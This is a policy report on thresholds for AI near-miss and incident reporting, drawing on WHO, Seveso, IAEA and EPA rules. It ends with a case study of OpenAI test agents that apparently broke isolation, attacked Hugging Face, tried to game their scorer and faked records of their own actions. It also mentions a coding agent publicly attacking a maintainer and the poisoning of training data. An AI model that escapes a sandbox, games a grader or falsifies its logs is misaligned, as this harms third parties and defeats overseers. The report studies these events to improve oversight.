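AI developers could apply the same idea to some of their safeguards. A developer might have to report that a test environment had an open path to the internet for eight hours, even if no agent used it. Such a rule would be harder to write for a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, because nobody can inspect that training, as they could a valve, to see whether it would have worked.

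### From the first case

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on disease outbreaks, combine a fixed list of diseases with a more flexible test. The list covers smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, and human influenza caused by a new subtype, and a country must notify the WHO of even one case. For new influenza, a laboratory-confirmed infection counts even if the person has no symptoms, so a country may have to report before there is any harm.

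For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The questions matter because a list can't name a disease that nobody has seen before. When doctors in Wuhan found a cluster of pneumonia cases in December 2019, they did not yet know the cause.

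Notification from the first case makes most sense when one case can lead directly to many more, as with an AI-powered worm or a model that copies its own weights to outside computers. The argument is weaker for a chatbot's isolated factual mistake, which does not spread by itself.

### Testing events against a developer's own claims

Ortega objects to the OECD's "could plausibly lead to" test because it doesn't give companies a clear way to decide whether an event meets it. In his example, a developer learns that someone will use its model to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If no expert on cyberattacks or water systems is on call, the developer's staff may not know whether the attack could plausibly threaten national security.

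Under his proposal, the developer does much of this work before releasing a frontier model. It writes a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. After release, an incident is "any event which weakens a claim" in that document. The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency can coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause, and order relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

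In Ortega's invented example, a developer has claimed that its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. It then discovers that an attacker has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The grid is still running, but the claim now looks doubtful, so the developer reports the event six hours later. The agency warns the grid's operator, finds out how the attacker got past the safeguards, and requires developers to test their models against the same method.

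This test is clear when the claim is specific. The developer only has to determine whether its safeguards performed as promised, not estimate how many people a blackout would have harmed. But Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that the agency review each case and require broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. These would cover more events, but they would bring back the problem he is trying to solve, because staff would have to judge how much cyber risk is unacceptable.

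Ortega also leaves open how much an event must weaken a claim. Read literally, his rule could make every successful jailbreak reportable. Numerical claims would help. Suppose a developer claims that no more than 1 in 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeeds. One success in 2,000 attempts is consistent with that claim, but ten are strong evidence against it, because at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten or more successes in 2,000 independent attempts is less than 1 in 20,000. Real attackers share methods, so their attempts are not independent, but the developer would at least have a number to check against the observed rate.

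The proposal applies only after public release. Ortega notes that developers could also write these cases for internal deployment, which would be needed to cover agents that escape from a test.

### Actual access and possible catastrophe

Some triggers for reporting a near miss require a judgement about hypothetical harm, and others don't. Suppose an AI agent finds a password, logs in to a hospital's network without permission, and then stops. If the trigger is unauthorised access to an outside system, the login alone requires a report. If the trigger is a more than 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a patient, someone has to estimate that chance to decide whether a report is required.

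To apply the second trigger, one analyst might estimate a 50% chance that the agent could have continued, a 20% chance that it would then have disrupted treatment, and a 10% chance that a patient would have died as a result. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100, so the developer must report. Another analyst might choose 5%, 4% and 5%, which gives 1 in 10,000, so the developer need not report. Both estimates are invented. The analysts would agree that the agent had entered the network, but they could not tell from the log-in records which estimate was better. A trigger of mass harm would also require guessing how far the damage would have spread.

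Observable triggers still require some judgement. An agent might open a private file that its owner had accidentally made public, or use an employee's account with the employee's permission but not the employer's. A law would have to specify whose permission counts. It would also require reports of trivial intrusions, such as an agent logging in to a neighbour's printer, and miss dangers that involve no intrusion, such as a model explaining how to make a pathogen.

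Reporting can be nearly complete when the event is easy to recognise. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. An intrusion is harder to notice than a bird strike, so AI developers would need to watch what their agents do to reach a similar rate.

A harm trigger also raises hypothetical questions. If a man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, his death is established, but the chatbot's part in it depends on what he would have done without the chatbot. Dixon and Frase's definition requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behavior, while the EU's also accepts an indirect one. Under both definitions, someone has to judge whether the AI system contributed.

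| Trigger | What the developer must establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | The injury, and the AI system's part in it | Every warning before someone is hurt |
| Unauthorised access to an outside system | What the agent entered, and that nobody with authority had allowed it | Dangers without an intrusion |
| Failure of a listed safeguard | That the safeguard did not work, or might not have worked if needed | Dangers that no listed safeguard addresses |
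| Weakened claim in a safety document | That the event is evidence against the claim | Dangers about which the developer made no claim |
| Possible mass harm | How likely the harm was, and how large | Events that the developer considers implausible as causes of disaster |

A law can therefore list the events that count as near misses, so that developers don't have to estimate hypothetical harm after each event. Regulators make that estimate instead, when they choose which events to list. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of crashes to decide that a fire in flight is worth reporting. AI regulators have much less experience, so their first list will probably include some harmless events and leave out some dangerous ones. Adding a broader test, like the WHO's four questions, would catch some of the dangerous events the list misses, but companies would be less certain about what they have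 to report.

### Penalties and confidentiality

Some objections to near-miss reporting are really about what happens to the reports. Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, either learning or accountability;
- who submits and receives reports;
- the type of incident, such as safety, security or rights;
- how far the danger has progressed, from a hazard to actual harm;
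- whether reporting is mandatory;
- who can learn the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

A reporting system that includes near misses covers dangers that have not yet caused harm. It does not require the government to publish the reports or fine the companies that submit them. According to Wei and Heim, researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. A legislature could follow that advice and still fine a company for concealing a near miss. In a survey of health-care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from use in lawsuits.

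Aviation also separates investigation from punishment. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot regulate airlines, so the FAA makes any new safety rules. NASA removes identifying details from the confidential reports it collects, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to penalise the people who sent them.

This arrangement may be harder to copy for AI. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions, and competition makes developers reluctant to share technical information. Removing names from reports would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are only a few frontier developers and a useful description of a near miss might identify the one responsible.

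## What chemical and radiation rules show about quantity and exposure

Governments have regulated chemical plants and radioactive sources by quantity for decades. Their rules show several ways to turn an amount into a threshold, and the accident histories of about 15,000 American plants show how well the amount stored predicts accidents. None of these rules deals with AI, so the parallels with AI are this report's inferences.

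### Adding up chemicals

In 1976 a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding area. The European Union's current law on major chemical accidents, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is known as Seveso III. It applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances.

The European Union sets two quantity thresholds for most of the hazardous substances it regulates. A site that reaches the lower threshold is "lower-tier" and must tell the authorities what it holds and have a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the upper threshold is "upper-tier" and must also write a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for ammonia.

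A site that stays below every individual threshold may still come under the directive, because of an addition rule:

**q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1**

Here q is the amount of a substance on the site and Q is its threshold. Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. With the lower-tier thresholds, the sum is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the directive applies. With the upper-tier thresholds, it is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the stricter duties do not apply.

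Dividing a substance's quantity by its threshold gives more weight to more dangerous substances. A tonne of chlorine counts five times as much as a tonne of ammonia under the lower-tier rule. The lower-tier threshold is 1 tonne for arsenic pentoxide and 5,000 tonnes for some fertilisers that contain potassium nitrate.

Under the rule, a site has to calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the directive applies if any of them reaches 1. Suppose a site stores 12 tonnes of bromine, which is toxic and has a threshold of 20 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, which is flammable and has a threshold of 50 tonnes. The health sum is 12/20, or 0.6, and the physical sum is 25/50, or 0.5. The directive doesn't apply to the site, even though the two sums add up to 1.1.

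Companies must count the largest quantity of a substance likely to be present at any one time, not the average. They can ignore a substance if they hold no more than 2% of its threshold and keep it where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

The sums do not include people, so a site gets the same total in empty countryside as next to a school. Upper-tier operators consider the neighbours at the next stage, when they write their safety reports, as do planning authorities when they decide how close people may build. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute in much the same way, as a first filter before anyone assesses the risk.

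The number of sites under the directive has hardly changed since 2018, rising by only 168 to about 11,000, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. Regulators who use compute thresholds can't expect the same stability, given forecasts that dozens of models will pass 10^26 operations within a few years.

### A separate test for accidents

Seveso III uses a different test to decide which accidents a member state must report to the European Commission. Under Annex VI, *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*, a major accident is notifiable if it meets any one of these criteria:

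- a fire, explosion or accidental release involving at least 5% of the upper-tier threshold, which is 1.25 tonnes for chlorine;
- a death, six people on the site in hospital for at least 24 hours, or one person from outside it in hospital for that long;
- an evacuation or confinement lasting more than 2 hours, if the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500;
- a loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service lasting more than 2 hours, if the same calculation gives at least 1,000;
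- damage of at least €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it, or homes outside it left unusable;
- lasting damage to a specified area of land or water, or effects in another country.

A large release can therefore be notifiable even if the wind carries the gas away from everyone. A smaller one is notifiable if it keeps 200 people out of their homes for three hours, which is 600 person-hours. Keeping 100 people out for four hours comes to only 400, which is too few. Because of the two-hour minimum, an evacuation of 10,000 people for 90 minutes does not count, even though it comes to 15,000 person-hours.

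The criteria are stricter about harm to outsiders. An accident must be reported if it puts one neighbour in hospital, but the threshold is six for people on the site, most of whom are workers with some training and equipment. An AI law could similarly distinguish harm to a company testing an agent from harm to a stranger whose computer the agent breaks into.

Annex VI also says that member states "should" report accidents and near misses that fall short of the numerical criteria if they consider them of particular technical interest for preventing major accidents. This is softer than the "must" that applies to the criteria, and the national authority, not the company, makes the choice.

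The amount a site stores determines whether the directive covers it, but an accident can become reportable because of the amount released, the number of people affected or the damage. An AI law that selects developers by compute could likewise use a separate test for which incidents they must report.

### Working backwards from an injury

Radiation safety offers a more direct way to base a quantity on exposure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Dangerous Quantities of Radioactive Material (D-Values)* (2006) gives a "D-value" for more than 400 radioactive isotopes. This is the amount that, if not kept under control, could kill someone or cause a permanent injury that reduces their quality of life.

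The agency works out these amounts from scenarios. In some of them, a person picks up an unshielded source without knowing what it is and carries it in a hand or a pocket, or spends days in the same room. In others, a fire or explosion scatters the material and people breathe it in or swallow it. For each scenario the calculation is roughly:

**dangerous amount = dose that causes severe injury ÷ dose received per unit of material**

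The scenario that gives the smallest dangerous amount sets the D-value. In an invented example, a dose of 1 unit causes severe injury, and carrying a source for ten hours gives 10 units per terabecquerel, a measure of radioactivity. The dangerous amount is then 0.1 terabecquerels. Carrying the source for 20 hours would lower the dangerous amount to 0.05 terabecquerels.

The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) uses an activity threshold for each isotope to define "high-activity" sealed sources. The threshold for americium-241, the isotope in many smoke detectors, is 0.06 terabecquerels, according to the text on EU Monitor. A typical detector contains less than a millionth of that. For any isotope missing from its own table, the directive adopts the IAEA's D-value.

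The IAEA ranks sources by dividing each source's activity by its D-value. A ratio of at least 1,000 puts a source in category 1, the most dangerous. Category 2 starts at 10, category 3 at 1 and category 4 at 0.01, and sources with lower ratios fall into category 5. A source with 0.6 terabecquerels of americium has a ratio of 10, so it belongs in category 2. The ratios of sources kept together can be added, much as in the Seveso rule.

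A D-value assumes one standard kind of exposure, so it is the same whether the source is in a locked vault or a scrapyard, and however many people live nearby. But anyone who thinks the threshold is wrong can say which assumption to change, such as how long a person carries the source.

### The ten-ton line

The US Clean Air Act sets a cruder threshold. The Act's text on govinfo, the US government's document site, defines a "major source" as a plant that emits, or could emit with its controls in place, at least 10 tons a year of any one hazardous air pollutant or 25 tons of any combination. Other stationary sources are "area sources". According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), major sources of the sterilising gas ethylene oxide had to use the "maximum achievable" control technology, while area sources needed only what was "generally available".

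The EPA's major-source rule is a classification rule because it assigns a plant to a legal category by the weight of its emissions, regardless of exposure. The standard thresholds treat a ton of methanol the same as a ton of benzene, which causes leukaemia. A plant that emits 11 tons of methanol in a desert is therefore a major source, while one that emits 9 tons of benzene in a city is not, unless its other pollutants take the total past 25 tons. The EPA can set a lower threshold for a more potent pollutant, but the adjustment is not automatic.

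The act's second stage is called residual-risk review. After plants have installed the required controls, the EPA estimates the remaining risk to people who live nearby and can tighten the standards. The act does not require this review for area sources under the weaker standard, so a plant's tonnage can affect whether anyone assesses its neighbours' exposure.

The two approaches can diverge widely for plants that sterilise medical equipment. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2024) reviewed 88 plants that use ethylene oxide, many of them near homes and schools. It found that about 23 posed high lifetime cancer risks to the surrounding communities, some of them among the highest the agency had found in any such review. It estimated that the new rule would cut the industry's emissions by about 21 tons a year, a reduction that an EPA press release (2024) put at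 more than 90%.

These figures imply that the 88 plants had emitted between 21 and 23 tons a year in total, or about a quarter of a ton each. About 40 average plants combined would reach the 10-ton line. Individual plants vary, and some may count as major sources because of what they could emit. Even so, a regulator who looked only at tons emitted would have paid little attention to this industry.

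The EPA's limit is on the risk to people. Once the rule is in full effect, emissions will not expose anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above 100 in a million, according to the EPA (2024). PBS's *EPA tightens limits on a chemical used to sterilize medical equipment* describes this level, 1 in 10,000, as the increase in risk that the agency generally considers acceptable. The agency also expected the number of people with a risk of at least 1 in a million to fall by about 92%. The rule may not remain in this form, because the EPA proposed in March 2026 to reconsider it, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a comment from a group of former EPA staff.

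The EPA had already reviewed the same industry in 2006. It reviewed the industry again because a 2016 assessment found that ethylene oxide was a far more potent carcinogen than the agency had thought. The gas had been just as dangerous in 2006, but a threshold in tons would not have reflected the new finding until somebody changed it.

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can also remove a category of plants that emit carcinogens from its list if no plant in it causes a cancer risk above 1 in a million for the most exposed person. The act told the EPA to list enough categories of small plants, called area sources, to cover 90% of area-source emissions of the 30 pollutants that most threatened health in the largest number of urban areas. A threshold for single plants misses these small sources, though many of them together can do as much damage as one large source.

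### Pounds, toxicity and people

American factories also have to report how many pounds of certain chemicals they release each year. The EPA (2024) explains in its methodology that it wanted to track effects on health and the environment better than pounds alone could, so it built a model called Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI). According to EPA's *Understanding RSEI Results*, the model produces two main measures:

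**RSEI Hazard = pounds × toxicity weight**

**RSEI Score = toxicity weight × estimated dose × exposed population**

The dose depends on where the chemical goes and how quickly it breaks down. In the invented example below, every pound released gives each neighbour the same dose, so the score is hazard multiplied by population.

| Factory | Pounds released | Toxicity weight | People exposed | Hazard | Score |
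|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 million |
| B | 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5 billion |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 million | 10 million |

Factory A ranks first by pounds released, Factory C by hazard, and Factory B by score. Factory B releases only a hundredth as much as Factory A.

Nationally, adding population to the measure has made less difference. EPA's *Hazard and Risk-Screening Trend* shows that from 2013 to 2022, pounds released fell by 12%, hazard by 22% and the risk score by 24%. The average toxicity of a pound therefore fell by about 11%, while the score per unit of hazard fell by less than 3%. Most of the gap between the trends in pounds and risk came from a shift away from the most toxic chemicals, including ethylene oxide, rather than from changes in who was exposed. This favors measuring hazard well before trying to count people, though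 a national total can hide large differences between towns.

The EPA warns that a high score does not prove that a factory is dangerous. A score can rise because more people have moved to the area, even if the factory releases no more than before. Multiplying by population can also hide a small group with heavy exposure, like factory C's ten neighbours. The agency therefore also publishes concentrations weighted by toxicity but not by population, which help to identify thinly populated places with heavy exposure.

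Lawmakers who set an exposure threshold for AI would also have to choose whether to count all users or, as the Clean Air Act does, look at the most exposed person.

### California's undefined exposures

California law requires fire and police agencies that respond to a workplace accident to notify Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, of serious injuries, illnesses and deaths. From January 1, 2027, AB 2321 will also require them to report "serious exposures", according to the National Law Review. The agencies must immediately telephone Cal/OSHA and notify the local district attorney. They could therefore have to report a gas leak even if no worker goes to hospital.

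The law does not define "serious exposure", so firefighters will have to decide whether it depends on the chemical, its concentration, how long workers breathed it or how many did. This flexibility helps when they meet an unfamiliar substance, but two crews could treat the same leak differently. An AI law that used "serious exposure" without a number or examples would create the same problem.

AB 2321 places the reporting duty on the emergency services, so a report can reach the regulator even if the employer would prefer to stay quiet. An AI law could usefully place a similar duty on a hospital or security firm that responds to an incident.

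### Whether stored quantities predict accidents

Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003), in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, tested whether American plants with more dangerous chemical stocks had more accidents. Under a rule that followed the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, a plant had to register and describe its accidents over the previous five years if it held more than a threshold quantity of any of 77 toxic or 63 flammable substances in a process. The study used the first set of reports, covering 1995 to 1999.

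A later report, Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, gives more detail. In the first round, 15,145 plants registered, and 7.7% of them reported at least one accident. The researchers measured each plant's stock as follows:

**total hazard = sum, over all chemicals, of log₂(largest quantity held ÷ threshold)**

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a chemical's stock adds 1 to the plant's total hazard. A plant with one chemical at 4 times its threshold and another at 8 times has a total hazard of 2 + 3 = 5. If it holds only threshold amounts, its total is 0.

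Total hazard was strongly associated with accidents. Fewer than 4% of plants with a total below 5 had an accident in the five years, compared with about 40% of those between 50 and 150. The figure approached 100% for totals of 300 to 400, though those estimates were less certain. The probability of an accident also rose with plant size, from less than 3% for plants with fewer than 10 employees to nearly 30% for those with 1,000, and then levelled off. Toxic chemicals were more closely associated with worker injuries, and flammable ones with property damage.

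This is good evidence that a weighted quantity can identify where accidents are more likely, but weaker evidence that larger stocks cause them. No plant could reach a total of 50 with one chemical, because it would need about a million billion times the threshold amount. High totals come from having many different stocks, which also means more pipes, valves and deliveries that can go wrong. Every plant in the data was above at least one threshold, so the study can't show whether the thresholds were set at the right level.

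Quantity and accident rates also moved in opposite directions over time. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 plants that reported in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Total hazard rose significantly, but accident rates fell, mainly because fewer accidents injured workers. The number of accidents with effects outside the plants did not fall. A regulator who looked only at the quantities stored would have expected more accidents. The rule may have made plants safer, or managers may have changed what they chose to report.

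Of the 6,057 people who received medical treatment without being admitted to hospital in the first round of reports, 4,624 were treated after a single release in Bogalusa, Louisiana, in 1995. *Environmental justice*, a follow-up study with data on 15,083 plants, separated the risk of having a hazardous plant nearby from the risk that the plant then has an accident. It found that accidents were more likely in counties with large African-American populations, even after allowing for the kinds of plants there, and stored quantity could not explain the difference.

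The number of registered plants fell from 15,145 to 12,065 between the two rounds, in large part because owners reduced their stocks or diluted their chemicals to get below the threshold. Some water-treatment plants replaced chlorine gas with other disinfectants. Kleindorfer and colleagues caution that some plants may have failed to register when required, and that companies calculated their quantities in different ways.

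### How far the comparison with AI goes

A chemical plant that cuts its stock to avoid a threshold usually becomes less dangerous, because there is less to leak. A developer that cuts its training compute is less certain to reduce the danger, because better training methods can make up for the lost compute, whereas better storage can't make 5 tonnes of chlorine as poisonous as 10.

A larger difference is that AI models can be copied. A company with ten tonnes of chlorine in one town has to make or buy another ten tonnes to have the same amount in a second, so its stock limits how much gas can escape. Once a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, it can run the model on one machine or on 100,000 without changing the training compute. A thief can also copy the weights and leave the original in place. Training compute therefore sets no comparable limit on exposure.

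It makes sense to add two leaks of toxic gas, because both can poison the same person. Capability does not add up across models in this way. Five models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations each have a combined total of 1.5 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, but together they don't have the abilities of one model trained with that much. A legislature could still use the sum to measure a company's size. Adding makes more sense for exposure, such as hours of use or the number of agents that can make payments.

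The figures of 10^25 and 10^26 also lack anything like the IAEA's scenarios. There is no agreed account of who gets access to a model at that level, what they do with it, how many people they hurt, and why the danger starts there and not at half or twice the amount. Someone could try to construct one by choosing a scenario, working out which capability it requires, and estimating the compute needed to produce that capability. That estimate would soon go out of date as training methods improved, whereas the radiation from a gram of americium is the same in every laboratory and hardly changes over a human lifetime.

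It would be easier to work backwards from a harm to a threshold for an agent's permissions. To use invented figures, suppose a regulator considers a loss of $500,000 severe and assumes that a company takes two hours to notice that a payment agent has gone wrong. The threshold would then be permission to spend $250,000 an hour. An agent that can make 100 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each could spend twice that, so its operator would have to report its failures. If the agent were limited to $1,000 per payment, it would fall below the threshold. A company could check its agents against such a threshold without estimating how capable they are.

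The accident studies were possible because every plant above a threshold, including those with no accidents, had to register its stocks and accident history. This let researchers calculate accident rates, which they could not have done from accident reports alone. A similar study of AI would need the training compute, tested capability and usage of every covered model, including those with no incidents. It would also need a sample of models below the threshold to find out whether the threshold is in the right place.

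## How the thresholds classify real AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues, who found no earlier attempt to test AI reporting criteria on real incidents, wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten cases. Their framework determines whether an incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than whether a company has to tell its own regulator. An assessor asks these questions in order:

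1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, for example because the AI was military?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control? If so, the assessor escalates it at once, whether or not anyone has been hurt.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
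5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure affecting other systems or countries?

"Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that the incident needs no international response.

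| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored spying | A group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up hacking in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexual deepfakes | Thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of others without consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers took under three minutes to reach 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
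| Psychological harm | About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for a mental-health crisis | Escalate |
| Hostile agent | A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities disrupted a plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
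| School shooting | OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about a user who later attacked a school | Discard |
| Russian influence campaign | Russia's military intelligence agency funded fake news made with generative AI | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A network of more than 280 websites fed Russian propaganda into chatbots' training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on events with a clear beginning and an obvious role for AI, such as the spying campaign that Anthropic detected and disrupted. Other outcomes depended more on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm, but each scored 3 in several. The scale had no way to combine those scores, but Gomez and colleagues judged the total harm in each case to be severe and escalated both. That seems right, but a team that applied the scale literally could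 have reached the opposite result.

Discarded incidents can still involve severe harm. The school shooting appears to be the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, which killed eight people. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 because of violent content. It did not tell the police because it judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. The company had no legal duty to report, so it could set that threshold itself.

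Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because AI could have been used to detect the attack but was not one of its causes. But the lawsuits against OpenAI also concern how ChatGPT answered a user who claimed to be a minor and described mental-health problems. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge ordered most of the conversations into the public record. If ChatGPT's answers encouraged the attacker, the case would pass the first criterion.

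Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria work. Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover particular kinds of risk, so the five that were escalated don't show that half of all AI incidents need an international response. The two Russian cases overlap, since both draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database. The exercise tested a new framework, so its criticisms of existing laws are based partly on reading those laws, not on applying each one to all ten cases.

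### Four causes of under-detection

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current rules that lead authorities to miss incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm that the developer can't see, such as what a user did after getting help with a weapon. They would instead require a report before harm if there is little time to intervene, if severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and if nobody can see both the danger and its result. They quote SB 53's whistleblower definition, which counts property damage from stolen weights. The definition that governs reporting is stricter, so their criticism applies even more strongly to it.

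Another pattern is assessing every incident alone, as California's catastrophe threshold does, which can hide a large harm made up of many small ones.

Developers also cannot apply some thresholds to the data they have. To report breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what counts as breaching each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its logs. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are much easier to apply, but a wide range of harms falls below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

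The last pattern is treating a continuing condition, such as psychological harm from chatbots, as an event. This harm affects people in many countries at once, so it always meets criteria about cross-border effects, and a constant alert is of no use to authorities.

Developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it, which Gomez and colleagues consider an argument for mandatory reporting. But even complete data from every AI company would not have revealed the Russian campaigns, which intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered.

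### The attack on Hugging Face

The stress test used the law as it stood in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents, from which it is supposed to be isolated |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
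| July 5 | After agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity, and the company starts to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

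The AI-testing nonprofit METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had hacking tasks that were impossible to complete, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them.

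OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to get the test answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI had not included that check, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but that the attack had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other online services and taken control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. By July 19, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers'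 data.

METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The team did not examine the earlier incidents during training, or how OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. It also relied on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Outsiders saw those transcripts only because OpenAI let them. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but legislators removed that requirement.

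Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Suppose California had required a report whenever agents in a closed test got onto the internet. If the clock had started in late May, when the internal team noticed this, a 15-day deadline would have produced a report by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack. If the clock had started only on July 5, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended. With a 72-hour deadline from July 5, it would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack began.

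An earlier report might not have helped much, because a company can only report what the right people inside it have recognised. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these statements, the office gave its conclusion but did not explain how each of SB 53's four clauses applies. The analysis below is an interpretation of the statute, and a court could disagree with it.

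The weights clause applies only if unauthorised access to a model's weights results in death or injury. Nobody has reported an injury, so the clause does not apply, regardless of what the agents accessed inside OpenAI's systems.

The incident comes closer to meeting the catastrophe clause. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of a catastrophic risk. But the attack did not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and there is no sign that it caused more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only under the looser reading of the clause, which also covers smaller harms.

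The loss-of-control clause also requires death or injury, so it would not apply even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had lost control.

Only the deception clause is open to much dispute. METR found that the agents researched how to fake or delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it on a small scale. The law's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

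OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and not the company's controls or monitoring, or that small-scale fakery does not demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The second argument is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world. Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings, so his statement does not settle whether the faked records change how the incident is classified.

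OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which covered deception whether or not it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. According to San Francisco Public Press, the original New York bill required reports even when serious harm was only possible, but New York later adopted California's definitions. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise confidential information.

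In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The attack could qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, which would have required a first report within five days. But a company may also notify a regulator as a precaution, so OpenAI's notification does not prove that EU law required it.

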